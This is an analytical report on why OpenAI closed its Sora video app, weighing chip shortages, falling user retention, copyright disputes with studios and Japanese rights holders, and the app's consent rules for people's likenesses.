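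A lack of chips does not explain all of these decisions. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI gave up adult mode after staff, advisers and investors objected. Shoppers had largely ignored Instant Checkout, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Cleaned House and Threw Out Sora, Disney, and More*. That week, at least, OpenAI was also dropping projects because they were unpopular or embarrassing.

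The business that OpenAI had chosen to favour grew. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. The Chinese report *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026) quotes Sarah Friar, the finance chief, as saying that revenue from business customers had doubled in those three months, while revenue from consumers rose by 20%, and that each now supplied about half the total. On these figures, business revenue rose from about $2.5 billion to $5 billion and accounted for roughly three-quarters of the growth.

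OpenAI has not published a separate figure for coding, but Friar named code first among the sources of growth, ahead of cybersecurity products and assistants for businesses, according to 东方财富网's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026).

Closing Sora may not have caused this growth. The Straits Times credits new models, large price cuts and a greater focus on agents, and OpenAI might have managed all of that with Sora still running. The app closed in April, but OpenAI's revenue grew by only 17% in the second quarter and accelerated only later. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% in the third quarter without freeing up chips by closing a video app, which suggests that demand was rising across the industry.

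The change of strategy did not make OpenAI profitable either. Its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, although 孙 notes that the loss shrank as a share of revenue. To show that the closure helped, one would need to know how many chips it freed, when, and how OpenAI then used them.

### A shortage of chips or a failed product

By March, the Sora app had lost more than half of the users it had at its peak. OpenAI may therefore have cited compute because a chip shortage was less embarrassing than admitting that the app had failed. Field (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress*, combines the two explanations, writing that Sora seemed to have used a huge amount of compute without earning enough to justify it, and that people in the industry thought its model was falling behind its competitors.

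The objection is reasonable because OpenAI's rule compares what it earns from using a chip for video with what it earns from using it for coding, so the result depends on how well each product is doing. OpenAI might have kept giving chips to a hugely successful video app even in a severe shortage. Google and xAI kept offering video during the same shortage, so it did not force every company to stop.

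Falling use also weakens part of OpenAI's case. As people make fewer videos, the app needs fewer chips, so much of its hardware becomes available for other work even before the app closes. OpenAI's argument therefore depends more on the cancelled training run, which would have needed its chips regardless of how many people used the app.

Altman has offered another reason, which doesn't fully fit either explanation. He said that making Sora succeed as a product in which people watch a lot of videos would have pushed OpenAI into "a bunch of decisions to win that we just didn't want to make". He seems to have meant the pressure on any company with a video feed to keep people watching, although MediaPost's *OpenAI, Disney* took him to mean that Sora might have grown too fast. OpenAI had promised at the launch not to design the app to keep people watching. If this concern was a major reason, the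 company might have closed the app even with plenty of chips, but the concern would not have given it a reason to close the API, which had no feed.

OpenAI's internal records could settle much of this. The history of the chip dashboard would show whether Sora was still using a large share of chips in March. The estimates for the cancelled run would show whether executives expected video in ChatGPT to lose money, or to make money but less than coding would. The records might also show whether OpenAI was turning away business customers that month for lack of capacity. The Sora API's accounts may be the most useful. If developers were paying more than their videos cost and OpenAI closed the service anyway, a chip shortage is the better explanation, because a company with spare chips has no reason to refuse profitable customers.

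If OpenAI gave up video only because it lacked chips, it should return to video when it has more of them. By early December it had not returned to video itself. In October it was negotiating to let a start-up adapt and sell Sora in exchange for shares, according to 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026). Those talks suggest that OpenAI still thought the model was worth something, but they don't show that it regretted closing the product.

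For now, the chip shortage is a better explanation than the app's failure for why OpenAI gave up video so completely. If the only problem had been an unpopular app, closing it would have been enough. OpenAI could have kept the API and moved video into ChatGPT, as it had planned to do before it saw the cost of the training run. The app's weak performance helps explain why OpenAI chose to cut video. Image generation also used scarce chips, but it was popular and ran on the GPT design, and OpenAI released a new version of it in September.

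## The view that the public lost interest

A simpler explanation for the closure is that people tried Sora, enjoyed it for a few weeks and stopped opening it, in which case more chips would not have saved the app. PetaPixel's *The Sora Embarrassment is a Reflection of OpenAI’s Juvenile Culture* (2026) compares the app to a silly toy and says "the novelty wore off". Broderick and Bumas, in *OpenAI’s Sora 2 started off scorching hot. Things have slowed down since*, describe a pattern they have seen with other AI products, in which many people try a product out of curiosity, most get bored, and heavy users and trolls remain.

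### What outsiders can measure

A download is one installation of the app from Apple's or Google's store. It doesn't show whether the person opened Sora a second time. Active users are the people who open the app in a given day, week or month. Retention is the share of new users who are still using the app some days after installing it. If 1,000 people install an app on 1 October and 80 of them open it on 31 October, its 30-day retention is 8%. When retention is low, the number of active users falls unless new people keep installing the app.

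Apple and Google do not publish full download and usage figures, so most public figures are estimates from firms such as Appfigures, Sensor Tower and Similarweb. These firms typically estimate downloads from an app's position in the store charts and from figures that some developers share with them. They estimate active users and retention from samples of phones. Their results can differ a good deal. *State of Consumer AI 2025* (Moore and Moore, 2025) put Sora's downloads at more than 12 million by mid-December, while Appfigures estimated a total of just under 10 million at the end of January.

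The estimates also cover only the phone app. They leave out people who used Sora on its website or through other companies' software, and people who watched Sora clips on TikTok or Instagram.

### Downloads and spending

According to Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam*, people downloaded Sora 100,000 times on its first day. It passed a million downloads in less than five days, faster than ChatGPT's app had, even though Sora worked only on iPhones and required an invitation. The comparison slightly exaggerates Sora's success, because ChatGPT's app came out months after its website, when many people were already using ChatGPT in a browser.

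Several articles have published Appfigures' monthly estimates. The table shows the totals from Neowin beside the separate iPhone and Android figures from Broderick and Bumas. The February total is from ContentGrip's *OpenAI shuts down Sora app after six months*.

| Month | Total (Neowin, ContentGrip) | iPhone (Broderick and Bumas) | Android (Broderick and Bumas) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5 million | 2.7 million, with launch day | not yet released |
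| November 2025 | 3.2 million | 1.9 million | 1.4 million |
| December 2025 | 2.2 million | 1.5 million | 1.7 million |
| January 2026 | 1.2 million | no figure | no figure |
| February 2026 | 1.1 million | no figure | no figure |

The two sets of figures for December differ by a million downloads, although both come from Appfigures. The firm may have revised its estimate between the two articles. Neowin's figures show downloads falling by about a third in December, while the other set shows them barely falling that month and collapsing in January.

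Total monthly downloads peaked in November, but iPhone downloads fell by about 30% from October to November, even though OpenAI had just made the app much easier to get. On 30 October, OpenAI let people in the United States, Canada, Japan and South Korea join without an invitation for a limited time, and it opened the app in Thailand, Taiwan and Vietnam, according to BGR's *Sora Gets Character Cameos, Invite-Free Access, And Expands To New Markets*. The Android version followed on 4 November. Dailey puts its first-day installs at 470,000 in *OpenAI’s Sora now sits at #71 in the US App Store*, a post on a personal blog. These new Android users masked the fading interest among iPhone owners for about a month.

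Several reports of the closure mention that downloads fell 45% in January, but that is only the fall from December. January's downloads were more than 60% below the November peak, and February's were 66% below it. January and February were almost equal, so the decline had nearly stopped by February. PetaPixel reports a 75% fall since the launch but names no source for it. A fall of that size from the peak would mean about 830,000 downloads a month, lower than any of the monthly estimates above.

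People were not abandoning AI apps in general. Sensor Tower estimates that worldwide downloads of generative AI apps doubled in 2025, to 3.8 billion (象先志, *AI这一年，倒下的APP们*, 2026).

Articles about the closure give two figures for the money people spent inside the app, $1.4 million and $2.1 million. Both come from Appfigures and are probably running totals from different dates. Neowin gave the lower figure for the period up to January, with $1.1 million of it from the United States. Spending peaked at $540,000 in December and fell 32% to about $370,000 in January. Two more months at roughly that rate would bring the total to about $2.1 million by the closure.

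PetaPixel wrongly treats the $1.4 million as Sora's total revenue. Most of Sora's revenue came from people who paid for ChatGPT Plus or Pro, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, and Appfigures' estimate does not include that revenue. How much of a $20 subscription to count as Sora's revenue is a matter of judgement, since most subscribers were presumably paying mainly for ChatGPT.

### How many people stayed

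Similarweb estimated that Sora peaked at about a million daily users worldwide, across iPhones and Android phones, in early November. The number had fallen to around 750,000 by mid-November and stayed there into early December, according to AIgazine. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the app had peaked at about a million users and then dropped below 500,000. Kotaku's summary of that article says these were daily users. The Journal's peak matches Similarweb's, but summaries of its article do not name a source for the lower number, which may come from OpenAI itself.

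Sensor Tower estimated that Sora had 4.7 million monthly users in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026). Dividing daily users by monthly users gives a rough idea of how often people open an app. Sora had at most 500,000 daily users, so its ratio was no more than about 11%, which means a typical monthly user opened it on about three days in the month. Moore and Moore give a ratio of 36% for ChatGPT, or about eleven days a month, and 21% for Google's Gemini. Sora's ratio is only approximate because it combines numbers from different sources, but the gap is wide.

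The best-sourced retention figure also comes from Moore and Moore, investors at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They cite a Sensor Tower estimate that fewer than 8% of Sora's users were still using it 30 days after installing it. For top consumer apps, the share is above 30%. Most apps retain few users, according to Chen's *New data shows losing 80% of mobile users is normal*, an older study of data from more than 125 million phones. Sora's estimated loss of more than 92% of its users in a month was poor even by that standard.

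RCTV gives much lower retention figures, 2% after seven days and 1% after 30, and credits them to Sensor Tower data shared by Olivia Moore. They do not appear in Moore's article, and they are hard to reconcile with the other estimates. People had downloaded Sora about six million times by the end of November. If 1% of them still opened it on a given day, it would have had about 60,000 daily users, but Similarweb counted around 750,000 in early December. New users could not have made up the difference, because only 70,000 to 100,000 people a day were installing the app, and on RCTV's figures nearly all of them would have left within a week. Retention of just under 8% would leave nearly 500,000 of the six million, which is much closer to Similarweb's count.

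The Sora team described a much livelier app in *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, an interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Rohan Sahai, who led the product team, said that almost everyone who got past the invitation screen made a video on the first day. When people came back, they made something about 70% of the time, and 30% of people posted videos to the feed. Users were making almost seven million clips a day. Even with a million daily users, that would average almost seven clips each, so some people were clearly very keen. But Sahai did not say how many people came back after the first day.

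### Why people left

Critics often blame the clips. Dailey suggests that Sora may have tested whether people enjoy a feed of nothing but AI slop. Some people inside OpenAI feared that low-quality videos would damage the company's brand, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*. Users also showed early signs of dissatisfaction. BGR's *OpenAI's Sora App Is A Massive Hit* reported a rating of only 2.8 stars out of five soon after the app passed a million downloads, although some of the low scores may have come from people without an invitation code.

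Others thought the early clips were very funny. In Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson admitted he had underestimated Sora, because so many of its videos were hilarious or featured the viewer's own friends. Dailey reports that Thompson later changed his mind, writing that AI would "never be human, which is what humans want most of all". The clips had not become worse in the meantime, so their quality alone cannot explain why people left when they did. Viewers may have tired of jokes they had enjoyed in the first weeks.

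A second possible cause is that Sora gave people few reasons to come back. RCTV argues that people make AI videos when they have a particular idea in mind, but open TikTok whenever they have a spare moment. This fits Sensor Tower's figures, which show that people spent an average of 13 minutes a day on Sora and 90 on TikTok, according to the Financial Times report summarised in Ben's Bites' *OpenAI hopes the Disney deal boosts Sora*.

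OpenAI had partly chosen this outcome by deciding not to maximise viewing time. Sahai told Sequoia Capital that the app sometimes interrupted people who were scrolling and suggested they make a video. But making a video takes an idea, and most people do not have a good one every day. The cameo feature also depended on having friends in the app. When the team tested it at OpenAI, cameos of colleagues filled the whole feed. A new user who knew nobody on Sora would have seen a much less personal feed.

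The stricter rules on famous characters came too early to explain the fall in daily users. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* reported eight days after the launch that users were struggling to make anything without getting a violation error, but daily use kept rising for about another month. The rules may still have done some harm that the arrival of new users hid. iPhone downloads fell between October and November, and the most popular reposts of Sora clips on other sites date from the first week or two, when people could still use almost any character. Fading novelty would have produced the same pattern, so the timing fits either cause.

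OpenAI also reduced the number of free videos. It first allowed 30 a day, but Bill Peebles said it would run out of chips if it kept doing so, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI moves Sora to paid model, discovers concept of paying for content*. On 28 November Peebles announced a limit of six a day for free users. "Our GPUs are melting," Peebles wrote, referring to the chips that run AI models, in a post quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI and Google quietly limit free Sora, Nano Banana Pro*. By then, Similarweb's count of daily users had fallen by a quarter. The limit could have contributed to the later fall to below 500,000, because it most affected people who made many videos. It probably had less effect on downloads, because few people would know about the limit before installing the app.

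Peebles' post weakens the claim that chips were irrelevant, because two months after the launch, the remaining users still wanted more videos than OpenAI was willing or able to make for free.

Finally, Sora clips seem to have lost viewers on other apps too. Broderick and Bumas point out that users could easily repost their clips to Instagram, YouTube and TikTok, which advertised Sora but gave the views to its rivals. Sora did not publish total views, so these reposts are the main evidence of how popular its videos were. Accounts that collected Sora clips got millions of views at first. In the first half of December, however, only 20 YouTube videos tagged as Sora's reached a million views, and one popular Instagram account had stopped posting after a few weeks. This suggests that viewers had not simply moved from Sora to other apps.

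The tags miss some clips, since people could post a video without saying where it came from. PetaPixel later described Sora videos, mostly of cats, as being all over social media towards the end of the year. Even so, the reposted clips that Broderick and Bumas could track lost viewers at about the same time as the app did.

The explanation that users lacked reasons to return fits the dates best. This would have affected every user from the first day, but new arrivals would have hidden the effect for a while. Daily use peaked just after OpenAI stopped requiring invitations and released the Android version, and it fell within two weeks.

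### What users wrote to each other

In *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms*, Shen, Bhatta and colleagues (2025) studied 254 comments on 41 Sora videos. They chose videos with at least ten comments and left out very short remarks. Two of the researchers sorted the comments into themes, adding more videos until they found no new themes.

Many commenters checked whether shadows, water and reflections in the videos behaved as they should. Some said they had forgotten they were watching AI. Others asked how to make similar clips, and the researchers concluded that viewers were turning into creators, as OpenAI had hoped.

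The study also found tension over remixing, one of Sora's main social features. The app encouraged it, but some users treated their prompts as property and accused others of stealing them. One advised a creator, "Protect your prompt, people will steal it." Several suspected that the other commenters were bots. Users also complained that moderation was inconsistent and shared ways around the filters, such as misspellings, emojis and other languages, but many told each other not to misuse real people's images.

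These complaints suggest some reasons a person might give up on Sora, but the researchers did not ask anyone who had left. They sampled people engaged enough to comment on the livelier videos, and the sample cannot show how common each opinion was among all users. Interviews with people who deleted the app after a week would be much better evidence about the decline.

### Meta's Vibes

A few days before Sora came out, Meta released a similar feed called Vibes inside its Meta AI app, which also contains a chatbot. Sora did far better in the app charts in the first week, which surprised Thompson, who had preferred Vibes.

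By mid-December the Meta AI app had 4.2 million daily users and 26.6 million monthly users, according to Sensor Tower estimates that Moore and Moore cite. The app had more than five times as many daily users as Sora and was growing steadily, mostly outside the United States. Early in 2026, Dailey found Vibes ranked above Sora among free photo and video apps in Apple's US App Store.

This is weak evidence that people will keep watching AI videos. The published totals do not separate people who opened the Meta AI app to watch Vibes from those who wanted the chatbot. Meta could also advertise the app to the large audiences of Facebook and Instagram.

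### A weak start or a failed idea

*Sayonara, Sora! Say Hello to Hollywood’s Uncertain Future Licensing to AI Giants* (2026), an analysis by the entertainment data company Luminate, accepts that interest fell steadily but argues that OpenAI gave up too soon. It says a more patient company could have built on the roughly five million monthly users Sora had in March. The app was less than six months old and had at first been available only by invitation, on iPhones, in two countries.

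The invitation requirement does little to explain Sora's download numbers, because iPhone downloads fell in the month after OpenAI relaxed it. The limited number of countries where Sora was available is a better explanation. According to Broderick and Bumas, TikTok had 18 million downloads in December and YouTube had five million, and both were available across most of the world. Sora's two or three million was respectable by comparison, but its problem was keeping people after they had installed it.

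Luminate also suggests that OpenAI may have been wrong to build a social network around the model. Moore and Moore made a similar distinction in December, calling Sora very successful as a creative tool but less so as a social app. Bloomberg's figures support them, showing that many people still wanted to make AI videos. Kling AI, a video generator from the Chinese company Kuaishou, had 7.8 million monthly users in March, well ahead of Sora, and its weekly audience grew by 4% in the week after OpenAI announced the closure.

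Luminate also cites a May 2025 survey by FTI Consulting, in which nearly half of respondents said they were likely to try a platform for making and sharing AI content. This is weaker evidence of demand, because people who try a platform may not stay. Millions of people tried Sora, and most of them soon left.

Sora had five million monthly users after six months, which might have pleased a start-up. But OpenAI was comparing it with ChatGPT, which had 800 to 900 million weekly users by Moore and Moore's estimate. Luminate doubts that even very rapid growth would have changed OpenAI's mind.

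## The view that copyright made Sora a liability

Many of the clips that made Sora popular in its first week starred characters that OpenAI had no licence to use. eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2* mentions SpongeBob SquarePants, Pikachu and Mario, and says that playing with favourite characters was one of the app's most popular uses. A third explanation for the closure is that Sora attracted its first users with other companies' property, so once the owners objected, OpenAI could either block the characters and lose those users or keep the characters and face lawsuits. Windows Central's *From Studio Ghibli to Square Enix, Japan's stand against OpenAI* makes part of this argument, saying that Sora's popularity was short-lived after Japanese companies complained.

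### The opt-out rule and its reversal

On 29 September 2025, the day before the launch, The Wall Street Journal reported that Sora would use copyrighted material unless the owner opted out. OpenAI had begun notifying talent agencies and studios only in the previous week, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's new Sora video generator to require copyright holders to opt out* (2025).

To opt out, owners had to fill in a form and name each character or flag particular videos. They could not ask OpenAI to block everything they owned, according to *OpenAI’s “Sora” Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (2025), an article on a Harvard law journal's website. Disney opted out early, and eWeek found that Sora refused to make Spider-Man or Darth Vader while many other companies' characters remained available. The copyright lawyer Jason Bloom called an opt-out arrangement unusual, because anyone who wants to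 use protected material normally has to get permission first (Haynes Boone's *Bloom in CNBC on OpenAI’s Copyright Gamble* (2025)).

Cartoon Brew reported that talent agencies and studios warned their clients to opt out. On 3 October, three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Sora update #1* that copyright owners would get "more granular control" over their characters, under a system much like the opt-in rule for cameos. They would be able to specify how people could use their characters, "including not at all".

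Journalists and bloggers disagreed about what Altman's post meant. eWeek reported in its headline that OpenAI would let owners opt out. Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI copyright cases, took the post as a switch to opt-in (*After successful Sora PR, Sam Altman switches from opt-out to opt-in*, 2025). The difference matters to owners who have never contacted OpenAI, because Sora would refuse to make their characters under an opt-in rule but would keep making them under a more detailed opt-out rule. Altman's comparison with cameos suggests opt-in, but the post doesn't commit OpenAI to it.

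The blog also suggested that OpenAI may have provoked the row deliberately to get more coverage of the launch. The quick reversal is consistent with that theory, but also with OpenAI having misjudged how angry Hollywood would be.

In the same post, Altman wrote that people were making far more videos than OpenAI had expected, often for very small audiences, and that the company would "have to somehow make money for video generation". He also promised to try sharing some of that revenue with owners who allowed their characters in Sora. A clip with a licensed character would therefore have cost OpenAI a share of any revenue on top of the cost of computing, when the app had almost no revenue.

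### The studios and the Japanese companies

The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big American studios, was not satisfied. Its chairman, Charles Rivkin, said on 6 October that videos infringing its members' films, shows and characters had "proliferated" on Sora and across social media (Motion Picture Association's *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025)). He noted that OpenAI had promised new controls only "soon", and said that preventing infringement was OpenAI's job, not the copyright owners'. He was objecting to the opt-out system itself, so a better opt-out form would not have resolved his complaint.

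The Content Overseas Distribution Association (CODA) works against piracy of Japanese films, comics, animation and games abroad. On 27 October, CODA (2025) sent OpenAI a written request saying that a large portion of Sora 2's output closely resembled Japanese content, and attributed this to OpenAI having trained the model on that content. CODA wrote on behalf of 36 companies, including the animation house Studio Ghibli and the games publisher Square Enix, according to GamesRadar+'s *Studio Ghibli, Square Enix, Bandai Namco and more Japanese companies demand OpenAI*.

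CODA wanted OpenAI to stop training on its members' work without permission and to answer their claims of infringement. It argued that Japanese law requires permission beforehand, so letting owners object later does not excuse the earlier use (PocketGamer.biz's *Japan’s CODA urges OpenAI to stop using member content to train models*). Japan's copyright law has a broad exception for machine learning. CODA said that copying during training may infringe when the finished model reproduces specific works, which is a narrower claim than some headlines suggested.

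### What Sora blocked afterwards

OpenAI tightened the app's filters within days, which led to the complaints that 404 Media reported. But the filters still missed some material. Shen and colleagues found that users shared ways around them, and Altman had warned that some "edge cases" would get through.

Blocking a character is harder than blocking a name. A filter can reject any prompt that contains the word "Pikachu", but a user can instead ask for a plump yellow mouse with red cheeks and a tail like a lightning bolt. To catch this, OpenAI would need software that recognises Pikachu in the finished video, in any pose or drawing style. Software sensitive enough to flag slight resemblances would also block videos of other yellow mice.

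Roytburg describes a related difficulty that the law professor Matthew Sag calls the "Snoopy problem". Models tend to memorise some of their training material, and copyright protects characters in the abstract, so a new picture of Snoopy can infringe without matching any picture that Charles Schulz drew. Sag thought AI companies had to either filter aggressively or buy licences.

Nobody has published a count of the infringing clips Sora made before or after the change. CODA's request in late October suggests that the problem continued, but some of the clips CODA had in mind may date from Sora's first days. A clip can also resemble Japanese animation without infringing copyright, since nobody owns the general look of the style.

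### Why a generated clip can break the law

Suppose a user types "SpongeBob gives a speech as a dictator" (eWeek mentions a clip much like this) and Sora makes the video. Under American copyright law, the owner of a show controls copies of it, new works based on it, and the public showing or distribution of either. The law also protects a sufficiently distinctive character apart from any one episode. The clip copies SpongeBob, so it infringes unless the owner has agreed or an exception applies.

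The main exception is fair use. A court considers the purpose of the copying as well as the harm to the owner's market, so a parody that comments on the cartoon has a better chance than a clip that only borrows a popular character. In CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025), Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, expected many of Sora's cartoon clips to infringe and thought OpenAI was exposing itself to "quite a lot of copyright lawsuits".

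Training raises a separate copyright question from outputs. To train a video model, a company copies a huge number of videos onto its own machines, whether or not users later ask for a character like SpongeBob. Plaintiffs usually list training and outputs as separate claims. In the publisher Ziff Davis's case against OpenAI, for example, the court's *Opinion and Order* (2025) lists nine claims, including infringement by training, infringement by ChatGPT's outputs and contributory infringement.

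Sag considered the AI companies' defence of training "very strong" after two rulings in cases against Anthropic and Meta. Sag thought the main legal risk came from outputs, and a successful defence of training would not have made a SpongeBob clip legal. Losing a case over outputs could also damage the defence of training, because Sag thought the fair-use argument would start to weaken if the model kept reproducing memorised material.

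### Who would have been liable

The user who asked for the SpongeBob clip and posted it might be liable, but a studio gains little by suing one fan. It would rather sue OpenAI, and it has two ways to do so.

One argument is that OpenAI itself copied SpongeBob, because its model made every frame on its own chips and its app showed the clip to other people. OpenAI could answer that the user chose the character and the software only carried out the instruction. American courts have not settled this, but in October 2025 Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss a similar claim about text, in which authors alleged that ChatGPT's outputs infringed their books. He relied on two outputs about novels by George R.R. Martin (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025)).

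The other way is contributory infringement, which makes a company liable for its users' infringement. This became much harder for studios to prove on 25 March 2026, the day after OpenAI announced the closure, when the Supreme Court ruled on a lawsuit against the internet provider Cox. Music companies had sued Cox over its customers' illegal file sharing. Cox had received notice of more than 160,000 suspected infringements, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). The court held that a provider is liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. To prove that intent, a copyright owner must show that the company induced the infringement or "sold a service tailored to infringement", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory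 Copyright Infringement*.

OpenAI soon benefited from the ruling. It asked for judgment against The New York Times on this point, and the newspaper abandoned its contributory infringement claim, as reported in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026). But OpenAI decided to close Sora before the ruling, when many courts could still hold a company liable for knowingly helping users infringe, so the risk would have looked larger to its lawyers in March than it did by summer.

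OpenAI's original opt-out resembled the rule that lets YouTube host other people's uploads. Under a 1998 American law, a website that stores material for its users can avoid damages if it meets certain conditions, including removing infringing items when the copyright owner complains. Scientific American's *Marilyn Monroe in Game of Thrones* compares Sora with early YouTube, which was full of infringing clips until a lawsuit pushed it to check every upload automatically.

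The comparison with YouTube helps show how a platform might remove infringing material, but it is less useful on the law. YouTube users upload finished videos, whereas OpenAI's model generated the pictures and sound in a Sora clip from a user's written prompt. The safe harbour might have covered OpenAI's storage of clips that users posted, but it probably would not have covered generating them.

The older Betamax ruling fits Sora poorly for a similar reason. Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* describes how Disney and Universal sued Sony over its Betamax video recorder. Sony won in 1984 because the machine had plenty of lawful uses. Sora did too, but Sony had no part in what customers recorded after buying the machine, whereas OpenAI ran the model each time and could refuse any request.

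### The cases that studios brought

No studio appears to have sued OpenAI over Sora. Three days after the announcement, Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026) listed studio suits over AI generators against only Midjourney, an American company best known for its image generator, and MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo. The suits against OpenAI came from authors and news publishers.

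The Midjourney case is the closest guide to what OpenAI might have faced. Disney and Universal filed it on 11 June 2025. It was the first suit by major Hollywood studios against a generative AI company, according to *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney* (Radel-Cormann, 2025). The studios' examples included the prompt "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie". Warner Bros. sued separately that September, and the court joined the two cases. The studios object to Midjourney's training and its outputs, and the case now covers its video model as well as its images.

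A year and a half later, the court still has not decided whether Midjourney infringed anything. Most of the argument in 2026 was about evidence. In *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*, law professor Tushnet (2026) describes a June ruling by Magistrate Judge Joel Richlin. Midjourney had asked for information about how the studios use AI themselves and for every prompt their lawyers had tried while preparing the complaint. Richlin allowed only part of the first request and refused most of the second, noting that the case involved tens of millions of subscribers' prompts. Daily Journal's *Midjourney presses studios for broader AI discovery in copyright case* (2026) reports that in August the main judge, John Kronstadt, questioned whether the limits on the first request were too strict.

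Midjourney also relied on the Cox ruling in July, when it asked Kronstadt to throw out the contributory claim, arguing there was no evidence it had encouraged users to make copyrighted material (Mealey's, *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026)). The studios replied that Cox still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement (Law360, *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). Kronstadt had not ruled by mid-October.

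The studios won access to Midjourney's training data under an order of 29 September. Midjourney must copy all the images and videos it used to train versions 4 to 8 of its image model, and its video model, into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control, and someone at the company must swear that nothing was left out (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image*, 2026). A suit over Sora could have led to a similar demand. OpenAI has never published a full account of the videos it trained on, and the prospect of handing them over might have worried the company more than the damages.

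If the studios win on outputs, the same reasoning would probably have applied to Sora, which also turned prompts into pictures on its owner's machines. OpenAI would have had better arguments than in the app's first week, because it could point to its filters and to the characters it had agreed to block. Tushnet worries that the June ruling makes it harder for a defendant to show how much effort an infringing output took, which is the evidence a company with strict filters would want. Studios could also have quoted Altman's enthusiasm for "interactive fan fiction" as encouragement to infringe, although he said in the same post that rights holders could refuse.

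MiniMax's defence would have been less useful to OpenAI. According to the law firm McKool Smith, MiniMax argues, among other things, that any copying took place outside the United States because it trains its models in China.

### Whether copyright led to the closure

The timing doesn't fit this explanation well. The copyright dispute peaked in October 2025. By December Disney, perhaps the most feared copyright owner, had agreed to license its characters, and OpenAI closed Sora more than three months later. In early 2026 Hollywood's loudest new complaints were about ByteDance's video model. There is no report of a studio threatening to sue OpenAI over Sora in the weeks before the closure, and in the internal messages that have become public, OpenAI's leaders talk about chips, coding and robotics.

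Closing the app was also a poor way to escape the risk. Copyright owners in the United States generally have three years to sue, so a studio could still sue over the clips from October 2025. OpenAI went on selling Sora 2 to developers until September 2026, though its own notice period was six months. It also kept ChatGPT's image generator, and a still picture of SpongeBob raises much the same legal questions as a video of him.

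The likely damages also do not look decisive. In the United States, a copyright owner can usually claim up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, however many clips copy it. A studio that proved wilful infringement of 200 works and was awarded the maximum for each would win $30 million, about a month of Sora's reported losses. Several studios together could have asked for far more, and a court order restricting the model might have hurt OpenAI more than the damages. But OpenAI already faced comparable risks over ChatGPT, and nobody there suggested closing it.

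The best reply is that Disney's licence resolved the copyright problem only with Disney. The Motion Picture Association's members also include Netflix, Paramount, Sony, Universal, Warner Bros. Discovery and Amazon's studios, and CODA had written on behalf of 36 companies. Of the three characters that eWeek picked out from the first week, SpongeBob belongs to Paramount, and Mario and Pikachu belong to Nintendo and its partners. To bring back the Sora that people had enjoyed in early October, OpenAI would have needed agreements with many other owners, who now knew that it had offered Disney warrants.

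This is a good reason to think that copyright made Sora harder to grow, but a weaker reason to think that copyright closed it, because OpenAI could keep refusing requests for any character whose owner had not signed a deal. According to *Midjourney*, a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026), the studios' lead lawyer in the Midjourney case, David Singer, said they wanted that company to stop copying their films and shows, not to shut it down. If the studios wanted the same from OpenAI, better filters would have largely satisfied them. The app would have been duller with those filters, and OpenAI would still have had to find the chips to run it.

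## The view that faces and false videos made Sora a liability

Critics who call Sora a liability usually have in mind people's rights over their own faces and voices, as well as studios' rights over characters such as SpongeBob SquarePants. Copyright protects the characters but not a person's face or voice. In the United States, those are mostly protected by the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name, voice and appearance. Each state defines that right differently. Critics also say people could use the app to make convincing fake news.

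### The consent rules

From launch, OpenAI had stricter rules for living people than for cartoon characters. According to OpenAI's system card, Sora 2 would refuse to make videos of public figures from a written prompt and would block videos of any other real person who had not recorded a cameo. Users also could not upload photographs of people, which closed an obvious way around the rule, and at launch they could not upload videos at all.

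Cameo owners could choose who used their likeness and set rules for how it behaved. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) gives the example of always wearing a fedora. Videos of real people also went through extra filters for nudity, graphic violence and material that might aid fraud.

Dead people could not consent by recording a cameo, and OpenAI did not ask their families for consent. Users made fake footage of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025). The system card's ban on public figures, read literally, would have covered all four, but OpenAI evidently applied it only to living people.

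Consent also did not always protect the people who gave it. The journalist Katie Notopoulos let anyone on Sora use her cameo, and a stranger made a video in which she appeared pregnant. The stranger's whole profile consisted of similar videos of women, which Notopoulos recognised as fetish content. Willison, who quotes her account, thought the problem might be impossible to solve because no filter could recognise every fetish. A clip of a pregnant woman breaks no obvious rule, and a filter that checks a single clip cannot detect why someone made it.

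### Martin Luther King Jr. and other dead celebrities

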